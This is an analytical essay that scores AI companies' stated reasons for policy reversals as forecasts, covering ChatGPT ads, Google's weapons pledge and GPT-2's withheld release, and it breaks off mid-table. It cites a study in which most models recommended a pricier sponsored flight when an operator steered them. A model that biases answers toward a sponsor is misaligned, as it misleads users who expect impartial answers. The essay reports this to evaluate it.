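# Scoring the predictions implied by AI labs' stated reasons for reversals

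## How a company's reason can be scored as a forecast

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made public promises about how they will build them. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit that published most of its research. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave its models away for some years. All four have since dropped or rewritten these positions.

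A reversal is a company's departure from a policy or commitment it had stated publicly, and the stated reason is the explanation the company gives at the time. Many stated reasons depend on something that has not happened yet. A company that withholds a model because criminals would misuse it is assuming that some criminals will want the model and be able to make it work. A company that takes investors' money because donations will not pay for its research is assuming that the research will stay expensive. An implied forecast is a claim about the future that must be true for the stated reason to justify the reversal. After a few years, anyone can compare that forecast with what happened, whereas outsiders can seldom tell whether a stated reason was sincere, which is the question commentators usually ask.

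### Six reversals and the OpenAI Charter

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take the file back. A model has open weights if anyone can download that file. A company can instead keep the model on its own servers and let customers use it through an interface called an API. The company can then charge customers, watch how they use the model and cut them off. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches humans across most cognitive work. OpenAI says its purpose is to bring AGI about safely.

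| Year | Old position | New position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI publishes its models | OpenAI holds back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator | People would misuse it |
| 2020 and 2025 | OpenAI, then Meta, favour open weights | Both keep their strongest models to themselves | Misuse, cost and safety |
| 2022–23 | OpenAI holds back models that it thinks risky | OpenAI releases one model after another to the public | Society needs time to adapt |
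| 2023 | OpenAI warns of a race to AGI | OpenAI argues for reaching AGI sooner | Delay lets spare computing hardware pile up, ready for a sudden jump |
| 2019–2026 | OpenAI is a nonprofit | OpenAI becomes a company with shareholders | AGI costs more than donors will give |
| 2026 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards lag | Anthropic withdraws the promise | A lone pause would hand the lead to less careful rivals |

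Several of these reversals depart from the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed the company to four principles. One, "broadly distributed benefits", committed OpenAI to using its influence over AGI for everyone's good and declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. Another, "technical leadership", meant staying at the cutting edge, because OpenAI believed safety advocacy alone would achieve too little. A third, "cooperative orientation", meant working with other institutions and, at that time, publishing most of its research.

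Under the principle of "long-term safety", OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It described a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In February 2023 OpenAI still cited this clause, along with a cap on its shareholders' returns. Euronews (2026) reported that the company published new principles without the clause in April 2026.

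In the Charter, OpenAI also forecast that it would need "substantial resources" and that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Both came true, but the first deserves more credit because OpenAI couldn't decide what AGI research would cost. The publishing forecast was closer to advance notice of a plan, since OpenAI alone decided how much it published.

### From a reason to a verdict

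Scoring a stated reason takes six steps.

1. Quote the reason in the company's own words from the time. Later retellings drift, and people who know how a story ended tend to believe that they saw it coming.
2. Write down what must happen for the reason to hold. One reason can require several things. "We need investors to build AGI safely" requires that AGI be expensive, that donors fall short and that investors leave the safety work alone, and each of these needs its own line.
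3. Fix a resolution criterion: the observable fact, with a date, that decides whether the forecast came true. Companies write "soon" and "in the future", so the scorer usually has to supply the date, if possible before looking at the outcome.
4. Separate plain predictions from counterfactual claims, which concern what would have happened under the policy that the company did not choose.
5. Find a rival forecast, meaning what informed critics predicted at the same time.
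6. Give a verdict.

There are five verdicts:

- borne out: the predicted event happened by the date;
- borne out late: it happened, but after the date;
- contradicted: the date passed without it, or the opposite happened;
- undecided: the date lies ahead, or the evidence is too thin;
- untestable: no observation could settle the matter.

Counterfactual claims cause the most trouble because typical stated reasons depend heavily on them. Nobody can observe whether "If we had not done this, something worse would have followed" is true. A company that kept the old policy can serve as a rough comparison, but companies differ in size, customers and money. Often the scorer can extract a plain prediction from the counterfactual claim and check that part. For example, "Without investors we would have fallen behind" is untestable as it stands, but it assumes that investors will put up the money, which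 can be checked.

Rival forecasts matter because a company earns little credit for predicting what everybody expects. If a company and its critics agree about the next year but disagree about the next five, the first year's events cannot show whose forecast is better, however well the company behaves.

### Worked example: advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as "a last resort for us for a business model", according to PC Gamer's *Here we go*. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) dates the talk, at Harvard, to October 2024, but Harvard Magazine (2024), which covered Altman's visit as it happened, dates it to 1 May. Altman argued that ads set a user's interests against those of the company providing the service. He also liked that ChatGPT's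 paying users could "know the answers they're getting are not influenced by advertisers", as quoted by Search Engine Land. Late in 2024 Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said that OpenAI had "no active plans to pursue advertising", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI could lose ChatGPT's unique selling point by chasing intrusive revenue streams*.

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test ads in the United States on its free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month tier. The test began on 9 February. Its stated reason was that ads would let more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Altman added on X that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay", according to an Associated Press report in Mathrubhumi (2026). Friar told a panel in Davos that OpenAI's mission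 was not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

"Last resort" left OpenAI free to make the change once other ways of earning money had run out. That condition is hard to reconcile with its January announcement, in which the company called its subscription and enterprise businesses "already strong". NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) instead connects the change with internal documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. If the projected loss drove the decision, then access was a rationalization, but the forecasts it implies can be scored either way.

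| Implied forecast | Resolution criterion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ads will not change ChatGPT's answers | Outside tests find that buying ads does not raise a brand's chance of a recommendation | End of 2027 |
| Users can always avoid ads | The Plus and Pro subscriptions carry none | October 2026 |
| Users will go on trusting ChatGPT | A survey or usage study from outside OpenAI finds no fall linked to ads | End of 2026 |
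| Ads will raise serious money | OpenAI meets its own target of $2.5 billion in 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| More people get good AI than would have without ads | None (counterfactual claim) | None |

The scorer chose the criteria and dates. OpenAI supplied only the revenue target, which Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported along with a goal of $100 billion by 2030.

The most important claim is OpenAI's flat statement that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Altman had earlier said, as quoted by Barchart, that changing the model's output for whoever paid more would be "a trust-destroying moment". So far outsiders have mostly measured where the ads appear. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the search-marketing software firm SE Ranking, found ads on 12,974 of 50,006 commercial queries, all below the answer. Communicate Online's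 *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes research that also found the ads "clearly separated from the LLM's response text", in what the researchers called a first phase. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports no publicly documented system at any company that openly auctions space inside the generated text.

Even if all of this is true, money could still influence the answers, because an ad below an answer does not show how the model chose its words. A proper test would ask ChatGPT the same shopping question many times, before and after a brand starts to advertise, and count how often it recommends that brand. Comparing free accounts with ad-free paid ones would help less, since OpenAI could alter the answers on both.

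Operators can steer a model's answers towards a sponsor. Wu and colleagues tested 23 leading models and found that most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently steered them to it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines that experiment, which measured what models do under such an instruction, not whether OpenAI gives one. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tracked 206,412 responses about 43 brands and claimed that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed starting on 1 December 2025, 46 days before the ads announcement. But OpenAI was not yet running ads in December, and a change in a model's answers can have many causes. The verdict on answer independence is therefore undecided.

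Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over the ads, made a precise rival forecast. She wrote that the first version would "probably follow those principles" but that later versions would not, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". The Decoder and SiliconANGLE (2026) both reported her warning. Since Hitzig and OpenAI both predicted that the company would follow its principles in 2026, its doing so this year wouldn't favour either forecast, so the criterion runs to the end of 2027. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* suggests judging the pledge by what the ad business does when its revenue target gets harder to hit.

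The ad format is already changing. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents that users can chat with after clicking an ad (Schwartz, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, 2026). According to Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026), OpenAI labels these chats and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers, so they do not break the promise. They also fulfil a small prediction OpenAI made in January, that users might "soon" be able to question an ad directly. The test began eight months later, so whether to mark the prediction "borne out" or "borne out late" depends on the date the scorer attaches to "soon".

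OpenAI's promise of a way to avoid ads had held as of October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported that ads had reached 89 countries by then and still appeared only on the Free and Go plans. The verdict on this promise is "borne out" for a period of about eight months. On trust, a March update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in August the company called its measures strong. It published no figures either time and chose the measures itself, so the verdict on trust is "undecided".

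OpenAI seems likely to fall short of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, announced an annualized run rate of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. Even if ads had earned that much every month since January, OpenAI would have taken in about $670 million by the end of August. To reach $2.5 billion, it would then need about $460 million a month for the rest of the year, five and a half times the August pace. Nate Elliot, an analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, also expects a miss. The outcome won't be known until December, and the target would be easier to meet if OpenAI meant a run rate of $2.5 billion by the end of the year, which is two and a half times the August rate.

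The remaining claim is the stated reason itself, that ads expand access. The broad claim can't be tested, because ChatGPT, which had more than a billion weekly users by the end of August, was growing before it carried ads, and nobody can observe how it would have grown without them. The claim does imply a narrower prediction, that free users would face fewer limits. OpenAI gives fewer daily messages to free users who opt out of ads, but its announcements don't state the limits before and after, and that difference could exist without any improvement for anyone else. The size of the ad business is another reason for caution, since its $1 billion run rate is about a fourteenth of the projected loss.

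### A reason that forecasts almost nothing

Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. Its post explaining the change, *Responsible AI*, mentions neither weapons nor surveillance. Google wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that "a global competition" for AI leadership was under way and that "democracies should lead in AI development". It concluded that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

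The verdict on Google's reason is untestable, because very little in the post can turn out false. The spread of AI and the competition were facts about 2025. "Democracies should lead" is a value judgment, which no event will confirm or refute. To get a forecast out of the post, the scorer has to add a claim such as "if Google went on refusing weapons work, democracies would fall behind", which is a counterfactual that Google never wrote. Google did promise to weigh whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh potential risks", but Google itself makes that judgment. A year later Google (2026) said the change reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", which is no easier to check.

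OpenAI named a specific thing that ads would not do, so critics can check whether it was right, but Google made no such claim and no future event can contradict its explanation. Ranking companies by their number of contradicted forecasts therefore rewards vagueness, so a ranking should also report the number of untestable reasons.

### The Brier score, and why it rarely applies

Stated probabilities allow finer comparisons between forecasters than five verdicts do. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no event, it is (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The score for several events is the average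 of their individual scores. All probabilities and outcomes in the table below are invented.

| Invented event | Company's p | Critic's p | Outcome o | Company's score | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | | 0.175 | 0.135 |

The company scores better on three of the four events but worse overall, because it was confident and wrong on event C. Forecasters also get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so announcing a higher or lower probability makes the expected score worse.

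None of this helps much with stated reasons, because companies seldom attach a probability to them. OpenAI's Charter gives a rare one, a "better-than-even chance", but uses it as a threshold for action rather than a prediction. OpenAI did not say how likely it thought it was to meet its $2.5 billion target. A scorer could translate "we expect" into 70% and "will" into 95%, but the score would then reflect the scorer's choices as much as the company's accuracy. Counterfactual claims have no outcome o to put into the formula. And a company that reverses itself a handful of times in a decade gives too few events for a meaningful average, particularly as the events tend to be correlated. If trust in ChatGPT collapsed, for example, ad revenue probably would too.

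### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it. If a company warns that criminals will misuse a model, and websites build filters and the police prepare, the crime wave may never happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misuse has a 60% chance of becoming serious if nobody takes precautions and a 10% chance if people do, and that a public warning makes precautions 80% likely. The chance of serious misuse after the warning is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%. The warning will therefore look wrong 80% of the time, even though the forecaster was right about the danger.

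Hitzig's forecast about ChatGPT's ads has this structure. Her warning drew attention to OpenAI's incentives, and The Decoder expected the debate to bring the company's ad practices "plenty of scrutiny". If OpenAI keeps ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers through 2027, the reason may be that she misjudged the company, or that people like her prompted journalists, researchers and rivals to watch it, and the scrutiny deterred it.

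A warning may fail to come true because people acted on it, so the scorer should restate it as a conditional, "if nobody does X, then Y", and look for X in the record. The scorer checks whether anyone took the precaution, whether they took it before the harm was due, and whether it was strong enough to have prevented the harm. If nobody did anything and the harm did not occur, the warning is contradicted. If serious precautions followed, the conditional may be untestable, unless some country, company or product went without them and can serve as a comparison. A company that says its own care prevented the harm needs evidence that its actions affected the people who would have caused it. If it only delayed a release by a few months, it may have changed very little.

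A forecast can also help make itself true. If a company drops a safety commitment because it expects its rivals to race ahead, it gives them a reason to do so. If they then race ahead, the forecast would still be scored as borne out, but that would be weak evidence that they would have raced ahead without the company's decision.

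## GPT-2 and the warning about misuse, 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and announced it on 14 February 2019. Given the first lines of a story or news article, GPT-2 could continue fluently for a page or more, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

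Researchers in the field usually published their trained models, but OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's stated reason, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was that people might use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

Nine months later, the company reversed itself again and published the full version. OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and that people found the full version's text only slightly more convincing than that of the version released in August. It also wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release, in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model, with checks in between.

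| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (124M) | Technical paper |
| May | 355M | Samples of text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774M | First edition of a report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion (1.5B) | Updated report and a better detector |

### The forecasts in the February post

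OpenAI listed four malicious uses that it could "imagine": writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). It said its decision would initially limit who could copy and publish the model, and would give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It also expected that safety concerns about publishing research "may grow over time".

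To justify withholding GPT-2, OpenAI needed to claim that people would soon misuse this particular model if they could get it. A weaker claim, that misuse was imaginable, could hardly be wrong. Keeping GPT-2 back would do little to prevent harm that came years later from much better models. OpenAI wrote about "large language models" in general, so the scorer should test the prediction separately for GPT-2 and its successors.

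| Implied forecast | Resolution criterion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People will misuse GPT-2 itself | Someone documents a real campaign that used it | November 2020, a year after full release |
| People will misuse language models in the four ways | Someone documents real cases of each | October 2026 |
| Withholding will limit early copies | No outsider publishes an equivalent of the full version | August 2019 |
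| Researchers will use the extra time | Other developers reconsider how they release models | November 2019 |
| Safety concerns about publishing will grow | Developers keep citing safety when they hold models back | October 2026 |

OpenAI gave no dates except a promise to discuss its strategy again in six months, so the third row ends in August. The scorer again supplied the other dates. OpenAI also called the decision an "experiment" and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", so a failed prediction here would not show that the company had been overconfident.

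### What critics predicted in 2019

Hugh Zhang called for the model's release in *OpenAI*, an article in The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society can defend itself against destructive technologies only by restricting them, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. He expected people to become more sceptical of text, as they had of photographs. He also judged that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

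Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. His main fear was astroturfing, the faking of popular support. People had spotted the fake comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission about net neutrality because nearly all followed the same formats, but GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied comments for any cause. He predicted that sites like Reddit would be "basically flooded" if someone published a complete model. He also predicted that someone would probably publish one within a few months, whatever OpenAI did.

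In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, did not take a side. He estimated that a month's training on 80 rented graphics processors would cost about $50,000, and doubled that to allow for trial and error. He thought another organization would need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2. He was sure somebody would use it maliciously, most likely a foreign government that wanted to expand a disinformation campaign. But a government could afford $100,000, so withholding the model would mainly stop small organizations, including those that might build defences.

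All three expected others to copy the model, so OpenAI and its critics get little credit for predicting it. They disagreed about whether publication would do visible damage, and how soon.

### Nine months of evidence

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. People in the lowest tier had few skills and little money. Those in the middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier, which security specialists call advanced persistent threats, consisted of skilled, well-funded groups, such as government-sponsored ones, with long-term aims.

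OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the participants understood little about machine learning, and OpenAI saw no sign that they had written any code. Their interest had faded by the middle of May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had caused the discussion. They concluded that threats from the lower tiers "are not as immediate as we previously thought", which is the closest OpenAI came in 2019 to scoring its own forecast.

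This evidence is a good guide to misuse by amateurs but a poor one to misuse by governments. A state-sponsored group has little reason to plan its work on a public forum, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by such groups. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI's monitoring was therefore weakest for the group that Howard considered the most likely culprit.

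OpenAI asked outside researchers to test how GPT-2 could be misused. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed its news stories. OpenAI reported in August that in an early experiment, in which a person picked out the better samples, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. The researchers then ran an experiment without human selection. They took 300 stories from each of the three larger versions, all continuing the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and used a program to remove stray advertisements. Two hundred people per version each rated one story for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

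| Version | Mean credibility score | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The gain from the 774M version to the full version was not statistically significant, although the full version's best stories did better than the 774M version's best. Several participants suspected "fake news", but none said that a machine might have written the story. OpenAI took the small gain as a reason to publish the full version. That reasoning is sound, but it depends on the 774M version having been released in August. OpenAI had published that version after the early Cornell results, which it said made it "generally more cautious" about releasing models. Once the 774M version was public, the full version added little. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, it can release a whole series without any single release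 seeming to add much.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned (further trained) separate copies on four small collections of texts: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist writings. They asked each model to continue the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The models quickly picked up the vocabulary and themes of their sources, though one trained on right-wing manifestos also produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity. The researchers measured keywords and topics, and did not test whether the text persuaded anyone. The study shows that extremists could have used GPT-2 for propaganda, but it does not show that any did.

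Detection was supposed to be part of the defence. OpenAI's best detector recognized text from the full version with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful system would need 99.9% or more. A hypothetical example shows why. If a website received 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 posts by people, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about 91% would be. Fine-tuning made detection harder. When OpenAI adapted GPT-2 to Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell from 83–85% to 76%.

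The Middlebury researchers found that even weak detectors could be useful to investigators. Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, missed most of their machine-generated extremist text but hardly ever labelled human writing as machine-generated. If such a detector flags even one or two per cent of the posts from a single network of accounts, investigators have good reason to look at the whole network.

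The forecast about copying held for roughly six months. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a model as large as the full version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that it could be done. The verdict on limiting early copies is "borne out", though for a short period. Zelikman's prediction of a public copy within a few months is "borne out late", if a few months means three or four.

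Other developers did use the time. Grover's developers released their model, which could also write fake news, in stages. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, withheld some of its own, and AI21, another developer, limited its public demonstration to a model about as large as the versions of GPT-2 already available. The verdict is "borne out", although OpenAI organized much of the discussion itself. The forecast that safety concerns would grow is also "borne out", since OpenAI and Meta have both cited misuse as a reason for keeping their strongest models closed. Like the Charter's forecast about publishing, this one was partly about OpenAI's own conduct.

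Solaiman and colleagues added a forecast that proved more useful than any in the February post. They wrote that getting convincing text out of GPT-2 without constant supervision was still difficult, which gave people a reason to build a public API for producing synthetic text at scale. An easy interface would let unskilled people do what only programmers could do before. They called this "a substantial threat", but could not tell when it would come.

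### Misuse of later models, 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, seven months after releasing the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI opened an API to its new models. The company found more misuse after 2020, partly because better models attracted more of it and partly because it could see how people used the API, which it could not do with downloaded copies of GPT-2.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described the first results. The company had stopped "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3, but misuse often took "different forms than we feared most". OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products or act out racist fantasies, neither of which had figured prominently in its risk assessments. It had limited the length of generated text because earlier propagandists had written long articles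 by hand, but a pilot study suggested that the limits did little to prevent violations. It now thought that short comments drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater danger. Zelikman had made almost exactly this argument three years earlier, so the rival forecast was better than OpenAI's on this point.

In February 2024 OpenAI began publishing reports on the people it had banned. The June 2025 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described ten cases, including comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines and influence campaigns with possible links to Russia and Iran. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. In that month's report, it found that a cyber actor and a criminal scam network had used AI to speed up their existing work. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) adds that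 the company saw no evidence of new kinds of attack, and that some offenders were removing well-known signs of AI from their text. Solaiman and colleagues had expected this kind of "cat and mouse game" between detectors and people trying to evade them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams, fake law firms and covert influence campaigns. This report and the earlier accounts together include at least a near match for each use on the 2019 list.

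| Use listed in February 2019 | Later case |
|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | A group linked to Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to write and translate its social media content (2026) |
| Impersonation | Scammers posed as real lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime unit (2026) |
| Fake or abusive social media posts | Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to come from different parts of the world posted batches of comments from ChatGPT (2026) |
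| Spam and phishing | Users promoted dubious medical products (2022), and Chinese-language accounts sought help with phishing (2025) |

Rybar's material only loosely matches the predicted use for news articles, because it appeared on social media. But Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, has written that all four predicted uses occurred. The verdict for language models as a class is "borne out late". The warning about a public API is "borne out", because hundreds of people tried to misuse one within two years.

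The verdict on the February post's warning of harm "at scale" is "undecided". OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and the number of networks it has banned doesn't show how much of the world's propaganda or fraud comes from language models. It also sees only its own services. One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, described an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that ran other models on its own computers. OpenAI could not verify claims by romance scammers in Cambodia that they were making thousands of dollars a day. The FBI issued a public alert about the fake law firms, which is independent evidence of the fraud but not of how much ChatGPT contributed to it. To settle the question, researchers outside the company would have to measure what share of propaganda, spam and phishing comes from AI, and whether it deceives more people than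 human-written text.

OpenAI thinks that AI-generated content was not "the decisive factor" in how well these campaigns did. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but one observation supports it. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and the difference seems to have come from the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Solaiman and colleagues suggested something similar in 2019, noting that large platforms fight abuse mainly by using signals such as internet addresses, timing and networks of contacts. They took some reassurance from this that cheaper text alone would not lead to major misuse.

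### Clark's retrospective

In *GPT-2 five years later*, published in his newsletter in 2024, Clark wrote that everything on the list had happened, "but it mostly happened with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He also thought the effects had so far been less significant than he had expected, since "the internet still has integrity". In his view, the most disruptive use was one that OpenAI had not listed. People were filling the web with low-grade text to earn money, which need not involve malice.

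The retrospective supports a verdict of "contradicted" on the forecast that people would misuse GPT-2 itself, although Clark's "mostly" allows for isolated cases and nobody can rule out secret use by governments. Zelikman's prediction about Reddit also fails for GPT-2, because OpenAI itself published the complete model and the predicted flood did not follow.

Clark attributed the mistake to how his team had imagined the people who would misuse the model. They had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with it, but few organizations resemble OpenAI. Misuse grew once products such as ChatGPT let anyone use a language model without programming. Clark had come close to this conclusion in 2019, when he co-wrote the November report, which warned about easy interfaces. He also regretted that OpenAI had listed most of the misuses without running experiments on them. The exception was news articles,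 and he thought research on those had made the debate more factual.

He also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies of it, because researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This claim is counterfactual and so can't be tested, but the Brown students' motive fits it. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at $250 to $500 by 2024, down from perhaps $100,000 in 2019, which was a deliberately high estimate. On those numbers, withholding a model can delay others for a few months or years, and the delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

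Clark's account of the forecasts is credible, since he co-wrote the February post and was admitting his own errors. The lesson he drew is less neutral. He used the episode to argue against several proposals for regulating AI, including licences for developers, and a false alarm suited that argument.

### The dispute of 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a different account of the company's handling of GPT-2. The company said it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so developers had to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release each model and learn from its use.

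Miles Brundage, who had worked on the 2019 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected. He called the handling of GPT-2 "100% consistent" with the company's current approach, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He denied that anyone had based the decision on an expectation that AGI would arrive suddenly. He was mainly worried about the burden of proof. If people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, he argued, a company can dismiss later concerns as alarmist and keep releasing models until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

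The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of OpenAI's motive more than OpenAI's newer one. That February, OpenAI gave the risk of misuse and the need for publishing norms as reasons for its decision, and did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. The documents also give the newer account some support. OpenAI hoped its experiment would become a case study for later decisions, and Zelikman praised it as low-stakes practice. Practice was therefore part of the reason from the start, although OpenAI did not connect it to any theory about how AGI would arrive.

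Brundage's description is also a little too tidy. In February OpenAI did not announce any plan to publish the larger versions. It adopted staged release in May, in an update to the original post, and by November it was describing the process as if it had chosen staged release from the start. The February text makes the decision look more improvised than either side's later account does.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi agreed that withholding GPT-2 had been a mistake but thought it dangerous to remember only that OpenAI "looked silly". He argued that developers who do not understand exactly why the caution was mistaken will draw the wrong lesson from it.

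### False alarm or successful precaution?

People did not misuse GPT-2 in the way OpenAI had feared, which could mean that OpenAI was wrong or that its precaution worked. This case is easier to judge than most because OpenAI ended the precaution itself, letting anyone download the full version from November 2019. If withholding the model had been the only thing preventing a wave of fake news and spam, the wave should have followed its release. The listed misuses mostly required better models and easier interfaces. Similarly, OpenAI found no misuse of the 774M version after releasing it in August, although readers judged its stories almost as credible as those from the full version.

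The evidence that the nine months gave society time to prepare is weak, though OpenAI could still argue that they did. In November its best detector was still too inaccurate to use alone, and none of the Cornell participants had suggested that a machine might be the author. Large platforms could recognize abusive accounts without reading their text, but they had developed those methods before GPT-2. The simplest explanation is that amateurs could not make GPT-2 work well enough to be useful, while experts either did not need it or used it where nobody was checking for it. The warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, and the precaution had little to do with the outcome.

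The decision may still have been reasonable. Withholding a model is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the delay prevents serious harm, L is the size of that harm and C is the cost of the delay. To use invented numbers again, if the harm would have cost society $100 million and the delay cost researchers $1 million in lost work, OpenAI needed only a 1% chance of preventing the harm to break even. A precaution with a 1% chance of being needed will look unnecessary 99 times out of 100. OpenAI never published an estimate of p, so nobody can tell whether its caution was out of proportion to the risk it believed it was taking.

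## Closing the models: OpenAI from 2020 and Meta from 2025

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, the far larger successor to GPT-2. From June 2020 customers could use it only through an API, and OpenAI has offered its flagship models on those terms ever since. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, but in 2025 it announced that it would be more careful about which models it released openly, and in 2026 it withheld the weights of its next major model.

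Companies often call downloadable models "open source". Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* explains that, strictly speaking, an open-source model also comes with its code and training data, which developers of open-weight models usually keep secret. The distinction matters little for misuse, because a criminal needs only the weights.

The two companies' leaders made forecasts that pulled in opposite directions, so each can serve as the rival forecast for the other.

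| Forecaster | Forecast | Resolution criterion | Date |
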